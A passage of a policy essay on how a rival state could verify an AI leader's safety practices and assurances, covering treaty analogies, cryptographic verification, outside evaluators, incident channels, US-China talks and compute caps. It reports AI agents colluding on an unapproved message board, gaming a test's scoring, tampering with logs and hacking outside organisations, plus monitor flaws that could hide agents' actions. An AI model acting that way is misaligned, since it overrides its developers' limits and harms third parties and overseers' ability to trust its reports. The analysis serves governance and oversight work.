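The treaty on Germany has been kept best, although Russia accused Germany in 2024 of breaking it by opening a multinational naval headquarters in Rostock. Germany denied any breach. The treaty's clear terms and legal form probably helped. It was also easy to keep, because once Poland was a member, NATO had little reason to want foreign troops or nuclear weapons in eastern Germany. The treaty therefore shows that a precise promise can survive a large power shift, but not that it can survive a strong temptation to break it.

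### What this means for promises about AI

A promise by a leader in AI not to use its systems "to dominate other countries" is about as vague as Baker's "eastward". Each side can sincerely read it differently, and a government that later wants more freedom will choose the reading that suits it. A promise never to use AI to disable another state's nuclear forces or their command systems would leave less room for dispute, because it refers to a specific act. It would also have to cover allies and companies, or a partner with the same models could carry out such an attack without the leader breaking its word.

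The rival should also check whether an assurance describes only present intentions or commits a government to future conduct. Genscher said there was "no intention" of extending NATO to the east, and the Founding Act used nearly the same words seven years later. Such statements can be honest and still leave a government free to change its mind. A leader that says it has no plans to use superintelligence against anyone has not committed itself or the next government to anything.

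Who makes the promise matters as much as its wording. Genscher had not cleared his speech with Kohl, and Bush replaced Baker's formula at about the time Baker was using it. In AI, the people closest to the technology are often company executives, who cannot bind their governments. A treaty, which needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, binds the United States more firmly than a president's promise, but it usually allows withdrawal. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences after giving the required six months' notice. If an AI lead could become decisive in four months, a rival would need a notice period much longer than four months.

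Gorbachev's example is most useful to a rival as a lesson in timing. The rival's bargaining power will also shrink as sabotage becomes harder, so it should ask for the assurance first and give up its means of pressure gradually, as the Soviet army left Germany over four years while German money arrived. A leader that wants to be believed could propose such an exchange itself, for example by accepting inspectors or limits in stages, each matched by a step from the rival, so that neither side has to give up everything first.

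Putting a promise in writing helps most with disputes over meaning and with successor governments. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's rights under the 1990 treaty, but it gained no rights from Gorbachev's private impression of what Baker had meant. A written promise gives much less protection against a government that knowingly breaks it. For that, the rival needs a remedy that works without the leader's consent, such as the automatic return of sanctions in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Ukraine had a signed promise without such a remedy, and the Soviet Union had neither a signed promise on enlargement nor a remedy.

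### Where the comparison fails

In early 1990, Moscow could offer its consent on Germany, and it worried mainly about German power. It did not threaten to attack the West to stop NATO from growing. A rival in AI would be giving up the option of preventive action against a danger it already saw coming, and it would know what became of the 1990 assurances, so it would probably bargain harder than Gorbachev did.

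The losses differ as well. Russia lost influence through enlargement and, in its leaders' eyes, security, but it kept its independence and its nuclear weapons. Its leaders had years to object, and it remained strong enough to invade Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine later. A rival facing a decisive strategic advantage could not count on having that time or strength.

NATO also grew in public, through announced invitations and parliamentary votes, whereas a government could prepare an AI-enabled attack in secret. The 1990 assurances also limited what third countries could do. Poland and others wanted to join NATO because they feared Russia, and Herbst argues that Russia's support for separatists in neighbouring states from the early 1990s justified that fear. To keep an informal promise to Moscow, Western leaders would have had to refuse countries that had never agreed to it. A country that leads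 in AI can stop using its own systems for a particular purpose without asking anyone else. If it promised instead to withhold advanced models or chips from its allies, it would face the same pressure that eastern Europe put on NATO.

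## Verified safety practices

A rival that fears loss of control mostly wants to know about the leader's current practices, including whether it contains and monitors dangerous systems, stops training when a system fails its tests, has a working way to shut the system down, and discloses accidents. Soviet leaders in 1990, by contrast, were concerned with what NATO would do ten years later, which they could not check.

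A domestic auditor could check these claims with help from courts, regulators and the press. A foreign state must allow that all of them may be protecting the leader, and it can't prosecute anyone who lies to it. It therefore needs evidence it can gather or test itself. But the leader would be showing this evidence to a government that may be planning sabotage.

| Claim | Evidence | How a foreign state could check it | What the leader exposes |
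|---|---|---|---|
| The leader contains and watches dangerous systems | Network plans, monitoring records, results of attempts to break out | Its experts attack a replica of the containment that holds a harmless model | The weak points of its defences |
| Training stops when tests fail | Pass marks fixed in advance, dated results, training records | It runs its own secret tests on saved versions of the model | The model's abilities, and the model itself if security fails |
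| A working shutdown exists | Drills, and a list of who can order a shutdown | Its inspectors choose the day of a drill and watch the power use fall | How to disable the project |
| The leader doesn't hide accidents | Incident reports, protected logs, staff testimony | It interviews staff and compares reports with its own intelligence | Embarrassing failures and unrepaired flaws |

Shutdown is the easiest safety practice to demonstrate, but a drill shows only that the leader can stop the known copies of its AI when nothing has gone wrong. It gives little evidence that the leader could stop a copy that has already escaped. The leader also has good reason to show inspectors the effect of a shutdown but keep the mechanism secret, since a saboteur could target the people and switches it depends on.

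Having to reveal information that a rival could exploit doesn't always rule out an agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in a 2025 RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although either could have used the information to choose targets.

### Testing a model without seeing it

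The leader will not hand its best model to a foreign government for testing, because a copy would be worth more to the rival than any assurance. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way round this. It works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the leader computes a "cryptographic commitment" for each saved version of the model, and for the training code and data. This is a short string calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The leader gives the strings to the rival.
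2. The two states together build and guard a neutral data centre, where neither can read the other's data.
3. When a check is due, the leader sends the files there in encrypted form. The computers recalculate the strings, and a match shows that these are the files the leader committed to earlier.
4. The rival sends in its own tests, which the leader hasn't seen. The computers run them and release only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail".

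The tests have to be secret, or the leader could train the model to pass them. But the leader then has to worry that a secret test is designed to steal the model. Baker and colleagues answer that a test returning only "pass" or "fail" reveals too little to steal much of the model, and that the agreed program can let a test run the model without reading its learned numbers.

Matching strings show that a file hasn't changed, but the leader could have committed to a harmless model while training a different one. The rival therefore needs a way to link the strings to what the chips did. Harack and colleagues propose two. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and confirm that nobody tampered with it. The other uses inspected devices on the data centre's network to make commitments for all traffic between machines.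 Baker and colleagues add a third, in which trusted computers repeat part of the declared training and compare the results, while sensors check that the chips' power use fits the declared work.

The rival can check even a promise to stop training. Suppose a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the rules forbid training it further. If the leader carries on, Baker and colleagues note, it will create a new model that performs better and has a suspect training history. The leader would have to hide the new model or invent a history that matches strings the rival already holds.

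The rival has to verify four things at once:

- the leader's reports of what its chips did are true
- the models it reported pass the tests
- it made no other large use of the chips it declared
- it has no large stock of undeclared chips

According to Baker and colleagues, a cheating leader would choose whichever of the four the rival is least able to check. If the rival would catch 90% of violations of the first three but only 40% of violations of the fourth, its chance of catching the leader is about 40%. Even excellent tests therefore give the rival little reassurance unless it can also count chips and look for hidden sites, which are tasks for an agreement on compute.

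### What is ready now

Most of the technology needed to verify safety practices doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules about data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install, though they admit that nobody knows the cost or difficulty at scale. Adding new functions to the chips themselves would take several years. The rival would also have to trust the chip manufacturer, because nobody can inspect an entire advanced chip without destroying it.

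Confidential computing is further along. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the American developer Anthropic to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and states are very skilled attackers. The pilot shows that the procedure works between parties that basically trust each other, which is easier than making it work between rivals.

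Baker and colleagues list staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work as verification methods that need relatively little preparation. Their weakness is that they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues think such methods are useful alongside others but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

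An episode at OpenAI, another leading American developer, shows how fragile this source can be. In October 2026 the company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who worry about talking to an American non-profit are unlikely to speak freely to a Chinese inspector, and doing so could also be a crime. An agreement would have to make such conversations legal and protect the people who take part.

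These measures will work only if governments want them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that key decision-makers are committed, and Harack and colleagues warn that without political will most AI computing will remain unverifiable.

### Proving that something did not happen

Two of the rival's four claims are negative claims, that the leader did not continue training after a failed test and that it did not hide an accident. One counterexample can refute a negative claim, but no number of clean inspections can prove it. Harack and colleagues count this asymmetry among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

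States deal with the problem by making a violation likely to leave traces and then sampling. Suppose the leader's training records consist of 10,000 segments, and inspectors check 300 at random. If the leader has falsified 1% of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it has falsified a single segment, the chance is 3%. (The figures are invented, but Baker and colleagues make the same general point, that sampling methods struggle to tell small violations from noise.)

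Sampling is well suited to catching a secret training run. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and such a project would have to falsify many records. An accident may last an afternoon and involve a few machines, so sampling is more likely to miss it. A rival should therefore have much more confidence in a verified halt than in a verified absence of accidents, and it should rely on other sources to learn about accidents, including the people they harm.

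Early commitments help here too. If the leader commits to its monitoring logs every few minutes, it can't rewrite them after something goes wrong. It could still switch off the logging beforehand, but the gap would be suspicious. Inspectors under nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and inspectors under an AI agreement could treat missing logs the same way.

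No treaty has ever achieved certainty about compliance. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told Congress in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He was defending a treaty on nuclear missiles, whose layers of inspection he considered good enough.

### How the accidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began using an unapproved shared message board. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, partly by tampering with logs. In the process they hacked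 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI therefore did not know that it had lost control of its agents. A promise to report accidents promptly covers only the accidents that the leader notices, so a rival would want to verify the leader's monitoring as well as its honesty.

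An independent account followed on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report marks, but OpenAI defined which days counted as part of the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

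The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants a fuller inquiry to answer, including whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. A foreign government would ask the same questions, since it cares less about one hacked company than about what the next model might do.

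Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. The reviewers could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

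Anthropic took longer to disclose some incidents. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). California later claimed in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has tested that number yet, but a rival's intelligence service would certainly try to find out which incidents it includes.

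This is still a great deal of disclosure for a competitive industry, and much of it is unflattering. It gives a rival that fears loss of control some evidence that American developers admit failures. It also gives that rival confirmed examples of what it fears and good reason to doubt that developers would discover the next failure in time.

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. At the end of the month the two companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that included work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

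The first evaluators have less freedom than this suggests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Assessors can talk freely only to approved employees and can't read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of groups but concludes that the terms fall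 short of Altman's pledge.

Early in October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to the sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, though it does reserve the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Anthropic's business ties to its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raise a further doubt. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

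Better contracts would not fix a more basic problem for a foreign government, which is that these evaluators are mostly American and the companies choose them. But some of the existing contract terms would be worth copying into an agreement between states. Apollo may explain publicly which questions it could not assess. If OpenAI declines to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal. An honest list of gaps is more useful to a rival than a clean report, because the rival then knows what to ask about next.

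The companies' behaviour also suggests which methods a leader might allow. They want to escort American researchers around their buildings for fear that trade secrets will reach a competitor, and they would resist officials from a hostile ministry far more strongly. Foreign inspectors could probably attend drills and interview selected staff, but they could not check the models themselves until something like the neutral data centre exists. In the meantime, evaluators from a third country that both governments trust might be a workable substitute.

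A law would give a rival firmer evidence than a company pledge. In June, Amodei called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, including tests for loss of control, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rival would notice if such an agency blocked an American company's most valuable product.

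### Safety cases before training

A safety case is meant to show a foreign government what the evaluators' separate findings together imply about a system's safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

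In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training the most capable new models. For a rival that fears loss of control, that is the right time, because a system could escape before its developer decides whether to release it.

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what an argument that an AI system is under control might contain. Its assessors will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If all four held, an outsider would have some reason to believe that the system was under control. If one did not, everyone could see which part of the argument had failed.

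Breaking the argument up like this also lets a foreign state accept three steps, reject the fourth and ask for a particular test, instead of accepting or refusing a general assurance. But the leader wrote the argument and may have left out the most awkward possibility. A case written before training also concerns a system nobody has built yet, so it would have to include new tests at agreed points in the training run, with a halt if the results contradict the forecast.

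### How much evidence would be enough

No current test proves that a very capable system will stay under control, and systems can behave differently when they recognise a test. Even without that difficulty, it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings that researchers tried, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR. Baker and colleagues treat this problem as separate from verification. A rival could be certain that the leader had followed every rule, but the rules could still be wrong.

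So the rival has to accept some remaining risk. How much it can accept depends on its other fear and on how much it would lose by acting. With the figures used earlier (C = 100, D = 80, K = 30), the highest acceptable chance that the leader loses control is:

| Chance that a leader in control turns on the rival (h) | Highest acceptable chance of losing control (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
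| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.4 | None |

These are shocking levels of risk for a danger to everyone, and they are so high because the rival's assumed loss from acting is very large. If the rival could delay the leader by quiet sabotage and lose only 10 by doing so, then with h at 0.1 it would wait only if it put q at about 2% or less. The leader therefore has to meet a higher standard of proof when the rival would lose little by sabotage.

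Suppose the rival's estimate, q, starts at 0.4. A project heading for a loss of control would pass the leader's safety tests half the time, and a sound project would pass 90% of the time. After a pass, q falls to 0.27, which is still too high for a rival with h at 0.1. A second pass lowers q to 0.17, and the rival waits. But the second pass lowers q this much only if the new tests can catch what the first ones missed. If they miss the same problems, q stays at 0.27 however many times the leader repeats them.

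The leader should therefore gather different kinds of evidence, such as secret tests, surprise drills and private interviews with engineers, which are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. If the leader halted a training run and was set back by it, that would probably persuade a rival more than another good score, because it would show how the leader responds to a bad one. This evidence goes out of date quickly, because a new model may have abilities that earlier tests weren't designed to measure. The rival would therefore need to check each new model before the leader used it widely. The leader can ask a rival with advanced projects of its own to accept the same checks.

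## Shared oversight and incident channels

Inspections can show a rival how careful the leader is, but they give the rival no say in what the leader does next. They also happen on agreed dates, so they may not reveal an accident when it happens. Under shared oversight, the rival would learn of accidents as they happen or have some authority over the project. The table lists the arrangements from the least authority to the most.

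| Arrangement | What the rival gains | What the leader gives up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of accidents | Time to protect itself | Secrecy about its failures | The leader notices late, or waits until it is sure |
| Exchange of testing methods | Better tests for its own models | Some knowledge of how to catch, or hide, dangerous abilities | The leader shares its tests but ignores their results |
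| Observers | A view of decisions as the leader makes them | Privacy, and some protection from spies | The leader decides in another room |
| Joint testing | Results it helped to produce | Sole judgement of what counts as a pass | The two governments read the same result differently |
| Joint power to halt | A way to stop the project without sabotage | Freedom to go ahead, and perhaps its lead | The rival halts a sound project to catch up, or the leader ignores the halt |
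| Jointly owned project | A share in decisions and results | Sole control of its most powerful technology | One owner seizes it |

Warnings, exchanges, observers and joint tests leave the leader free to go ahead whatever the rival thinks, which makes them easy to offer but limits what they can do. The rival that mainly fears loss of control (q = 0.4, h = 0.1) had an expected loss from waiting of 44.8. A warning doesn't make an accident less likely, but having time to disconnect its banks and power grid would reduce that rival's loss from an accident, C. With K at 30, C has to fall from 100 to below 63 before the rival will wait.

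Exchanging tests helps the leader too, since a rival with better tests is less likely to lose control of its own systems. Some tests are too dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon, for example, reveals part of how to build one. Joint testing has a Cold War precedent. In 1988, after years of argument about how to measure nuclear explosions, American and Soviet scientists each measured one at the other country's test site. Two governments that disagreed about AI tests could similarly try both sides' methods on an old model that neither minds exposing.

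### Who can order a halt

A power to halt projects could change the rival's decision much more, depending on whose agreement a halt requires. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous project and a 10% chance of wrongly wanting to stop a sound one, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can order a halt alone, they stop a dangerous project 96% of the time and a sound one 19% of the time. If both must agree, the figures are 64% and 1%.

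A rival that fears dominance must be able to halt the leader's project without the leader's agreement, because the leader won't stop a project that is going well for it. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of jointly controlled off-switches for destabilising projects, where it would also matter whether one party could trigger the switch alone.

The leader will suspect that a rival with the power to order halts would use it to catch up. The two could agree that every halt stops both countries' projects. Ordering one would then not help the rival catch up, so an order would be fairly good evidence that it was afraid. This works less well if the rival's own project is so small that stopping it hardly matters.

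A halt also affects only the chips the switch controls, and a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore it. The rival would have to trigger the halt before the leader gained that advantage, probably on unclear evidence.

### The American and Chinese record

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, little further cooperation on AI followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That goal is easy to share because it restricts neither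 government. The White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths but leaves out AI.

On 20 September Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). He had just held talks in New York with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade. When Xi's visit to Washington ended five days later, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits.

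According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the talks are not confined to systems that exceed human ability. Bessent suggested that they might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

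The dialogue is part of the trade talks. Bessent and He lead it and held its first session during the September negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They were to meet again by the end of November. However, China's foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

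Bessent gave more detail in a New York speech on 10 November, described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

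Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Xi asked for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). At the APEC summit there, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but added that "we have to watch it". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi describes no specific safety mechanism.

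The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from that interview. Humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the other two. "Involved" could also cover an officer who approves a thousand machine-chosen targets in an hour. No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing therefore has Bessent's recollection, which a later American government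 could easily disown.

On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, offered an assurance about dominance, saying that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026). In the same discussion he insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. US and Chinese military officials had met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters, but work on a memorandum on preventing accidents was going slowly. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time that year.

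### What the agreements leave out

Neither government has published a threshold for using the incident channel. It is not clear what kinds of incident would qualify or what notice each side would give (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The published accounts include no deadline, inspection rights or limit on development. The governments may have agreed on more in private, but the agencies that would carry out sabotage might not know about it.

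A rule that a rival could check would look more like the one that 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, adopted in Stockholm in 1986. They promised 42 days' notice of any military exercise with at least 13,000 troops, and invitations to observers if it had at least 17,000. States could check whether a neighbour had broken the rule by counting its troops. An AI version might require notice of every training run above a set size. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen were about global regulation, so they don't strictly rule out such a rule between two states, but he has shown little interest in one.

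Holding the dialogue within the trade talks is also a weakness. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A quarrel over tariffs could similarly interrupt the AI channel when it is needed. Treasury officials may be the wrong people to receive an urgent warning about a runaway system.

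For a rival that fears loss of control, the agreements are a small start, because someone has at least agreed to answer when called. They offer almost nothing to a rival that fears dominance, because a leader could keep a human in charge of every military decision and that human could still order the rival's subjugation. In the interview about human control, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

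### What a duty to warn would need

OpenAI's handling of an accident in Australia shows how a promise to warn can fail even between friendly parties. On 19 June 2026, one of its agents researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, shows three delays.

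| Delay | Length | Cause | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found the breach in a later review of old runs | Live monitoring, with a penalty for late discovery |
| From discovery to the email of 10 September | At least 29 days | The company was still checking the facts | A deadline in hours that allows incomplete reports |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox, and officials rated the impact low | A contact on duty at all hours, and an agreed scale of severity |

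OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to warn people even with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have been enough, because more than half of the delay may have come before discovery. A developer that monitored its agents badly would miss a deadline that started at the accident, which would give it a reason to monitor them better.

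A channel between governments adds another step, since a company must tell its own government before that government can tell the rival's. The leader therefore needs a domestic law that requires companies to report incidents. Australia is considering such a law for AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome one.

The governments also have to decide what is serious enough to report. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and a government that received all of these reports through an emergency channel would soon stop reading them carefully. The governments might reserve the channel for cases where an AI system enters another state's government, military or infrastructure networks, copies itself outside its developer's control, or keeps running after an order to stop. The Medicare breach would meet the first condition, even though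 Australian officials initially rated its impact as low.

If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing would probably have suspected espionage. A spy agency that was caught would also claim that its AI agent had broken in by accident. That explanation is much more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a spy would have kept quiet. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A fast warning therefore builds trust as well as helping to protect the victim, and it loses most of its value if the leader waits until the rival complains.

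States accepted a duty like this for nuclear accidents in 1986. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April, the Soviet Union announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others at once if an accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border. Neighbours can measure radiation, which helps to enforce that duty, but an intrusion by an AI agent may leave traces that nobody looks for. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the hack.

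### Joint projects and who holds the switch

Some proposals would remove the rival's need for warnings by making it a part owner. Under one plan, a Multinational AGI Consortium would build the most advanced AI, and its members would forbid anyone else to do so. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Another plan would concentrate most of the advanced chips in a few guarded sites under an international organisation, and let member states cut off a site that went beyond agreed limits. In principle, both plans would ease both fears, because the rival would see the safety work from inside and no single state would own the result. A project shared only by the United States and its allies would ease neither fear for China, and might worsen its fear of dominance by uniting its competitors.

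The main objection is that someone must hold the switch. Each way of sharing control leaves a person or group able to take over, or to block everyone else:

- If the members vote by majority, four out of seven can use the system against the other three. The rival would then fear a coalition instead of a single state.
- If every member has a veto, any of them can bring the work to a stop. A frustrated member may start a secret project of its own.
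- If each state holds part of the key that decrypts the model, neither can start it alone. But the machines have to decrypt the model to run it, so whoever guards them might copy it.
- If one state hosts the site, its soldiers can seize it.

A rival offered a share in an AI project on the leader's soil would have good reason to be wary, because the host could withhold what the project produces. In the 1970s, Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. The government that took power in the 1979 revolution first cancelled Iran's orders, but when it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

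Setting up a joint project is also difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the mines. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments, and the talks failed. In AI, the leader would want to keep its lead until the joint project worked, and the rival would have to trust it in the meantime. Engineers from both countries would also learn methods they could take home, which may help the rival catch up and make the leader less willing to begin.

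The objection doesn't rule out every joint project. A seizure by soldiers would at least be visible, whereas a leader working alone might reach a decisive advantage unnoticed. Two states could put the project in a neutral country, within range of both their missiles, so that either could destroy it if the other took it over. The rival would then rely more on its own missiles than on its vote. That protection would fail if the leader copied the model out first, or if the system became able to defend the site.

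## Compute and capability caps

A rival with a share in a joint AI project still depends on whoever guards the project. While a cap holds, neither state builds a system worth seizing. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the processing capacity that a training run uses or a state holds. A capability cap is an agreed ban on building systems that can do certain things, however much compute they use.

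A promise not to dominate leaves the power shift as large as before and requires the rival to trust the leader afterwards. A cap makes the shift smaller, so the rival needs less trust. In the earlier bargaining example, the rival would accept a fall in its chance of winning a later war from 0.5 to about 0.23 if it expected a generous leader, but only to about 0.43 if it expected a grasping one. The rival therefore still has to rely on the leader's goodwill under a loose cap, but very little under a tight one.

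The leader could also break the cap. If it would then need a year to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the rival would notice within two months and could act within four, breaking the cap would gain the leader little. If the leader needed only three months, the cap would reassure the rival hardly more than a promise would.

### What a state can cap

| Limit on | Unit | How to check it | Way round it |
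|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Operations | Training code, chip records, inspectors on site | Better methods, or a run split into undeclared pieces |
| Chips held | Chips, converted to a standard model | Sales records, site visits, power use | Hidden sites, or chips rented abroad |
| Pace of growth | New chips a year | Counts at the factories | Stockpiling before the limit starts |
| Dangerous abilities | Results on agreed tests | Secret tests on each new model | Training the model to fail the tests |
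| Automated AI research | Share of research that AI systems do | Chip records, interviews with researchers | Passing the research off as ordinary software work |

Many people would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much compute they use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) share this preference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty therefore limits computing operations, which are easy to define and count. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely.

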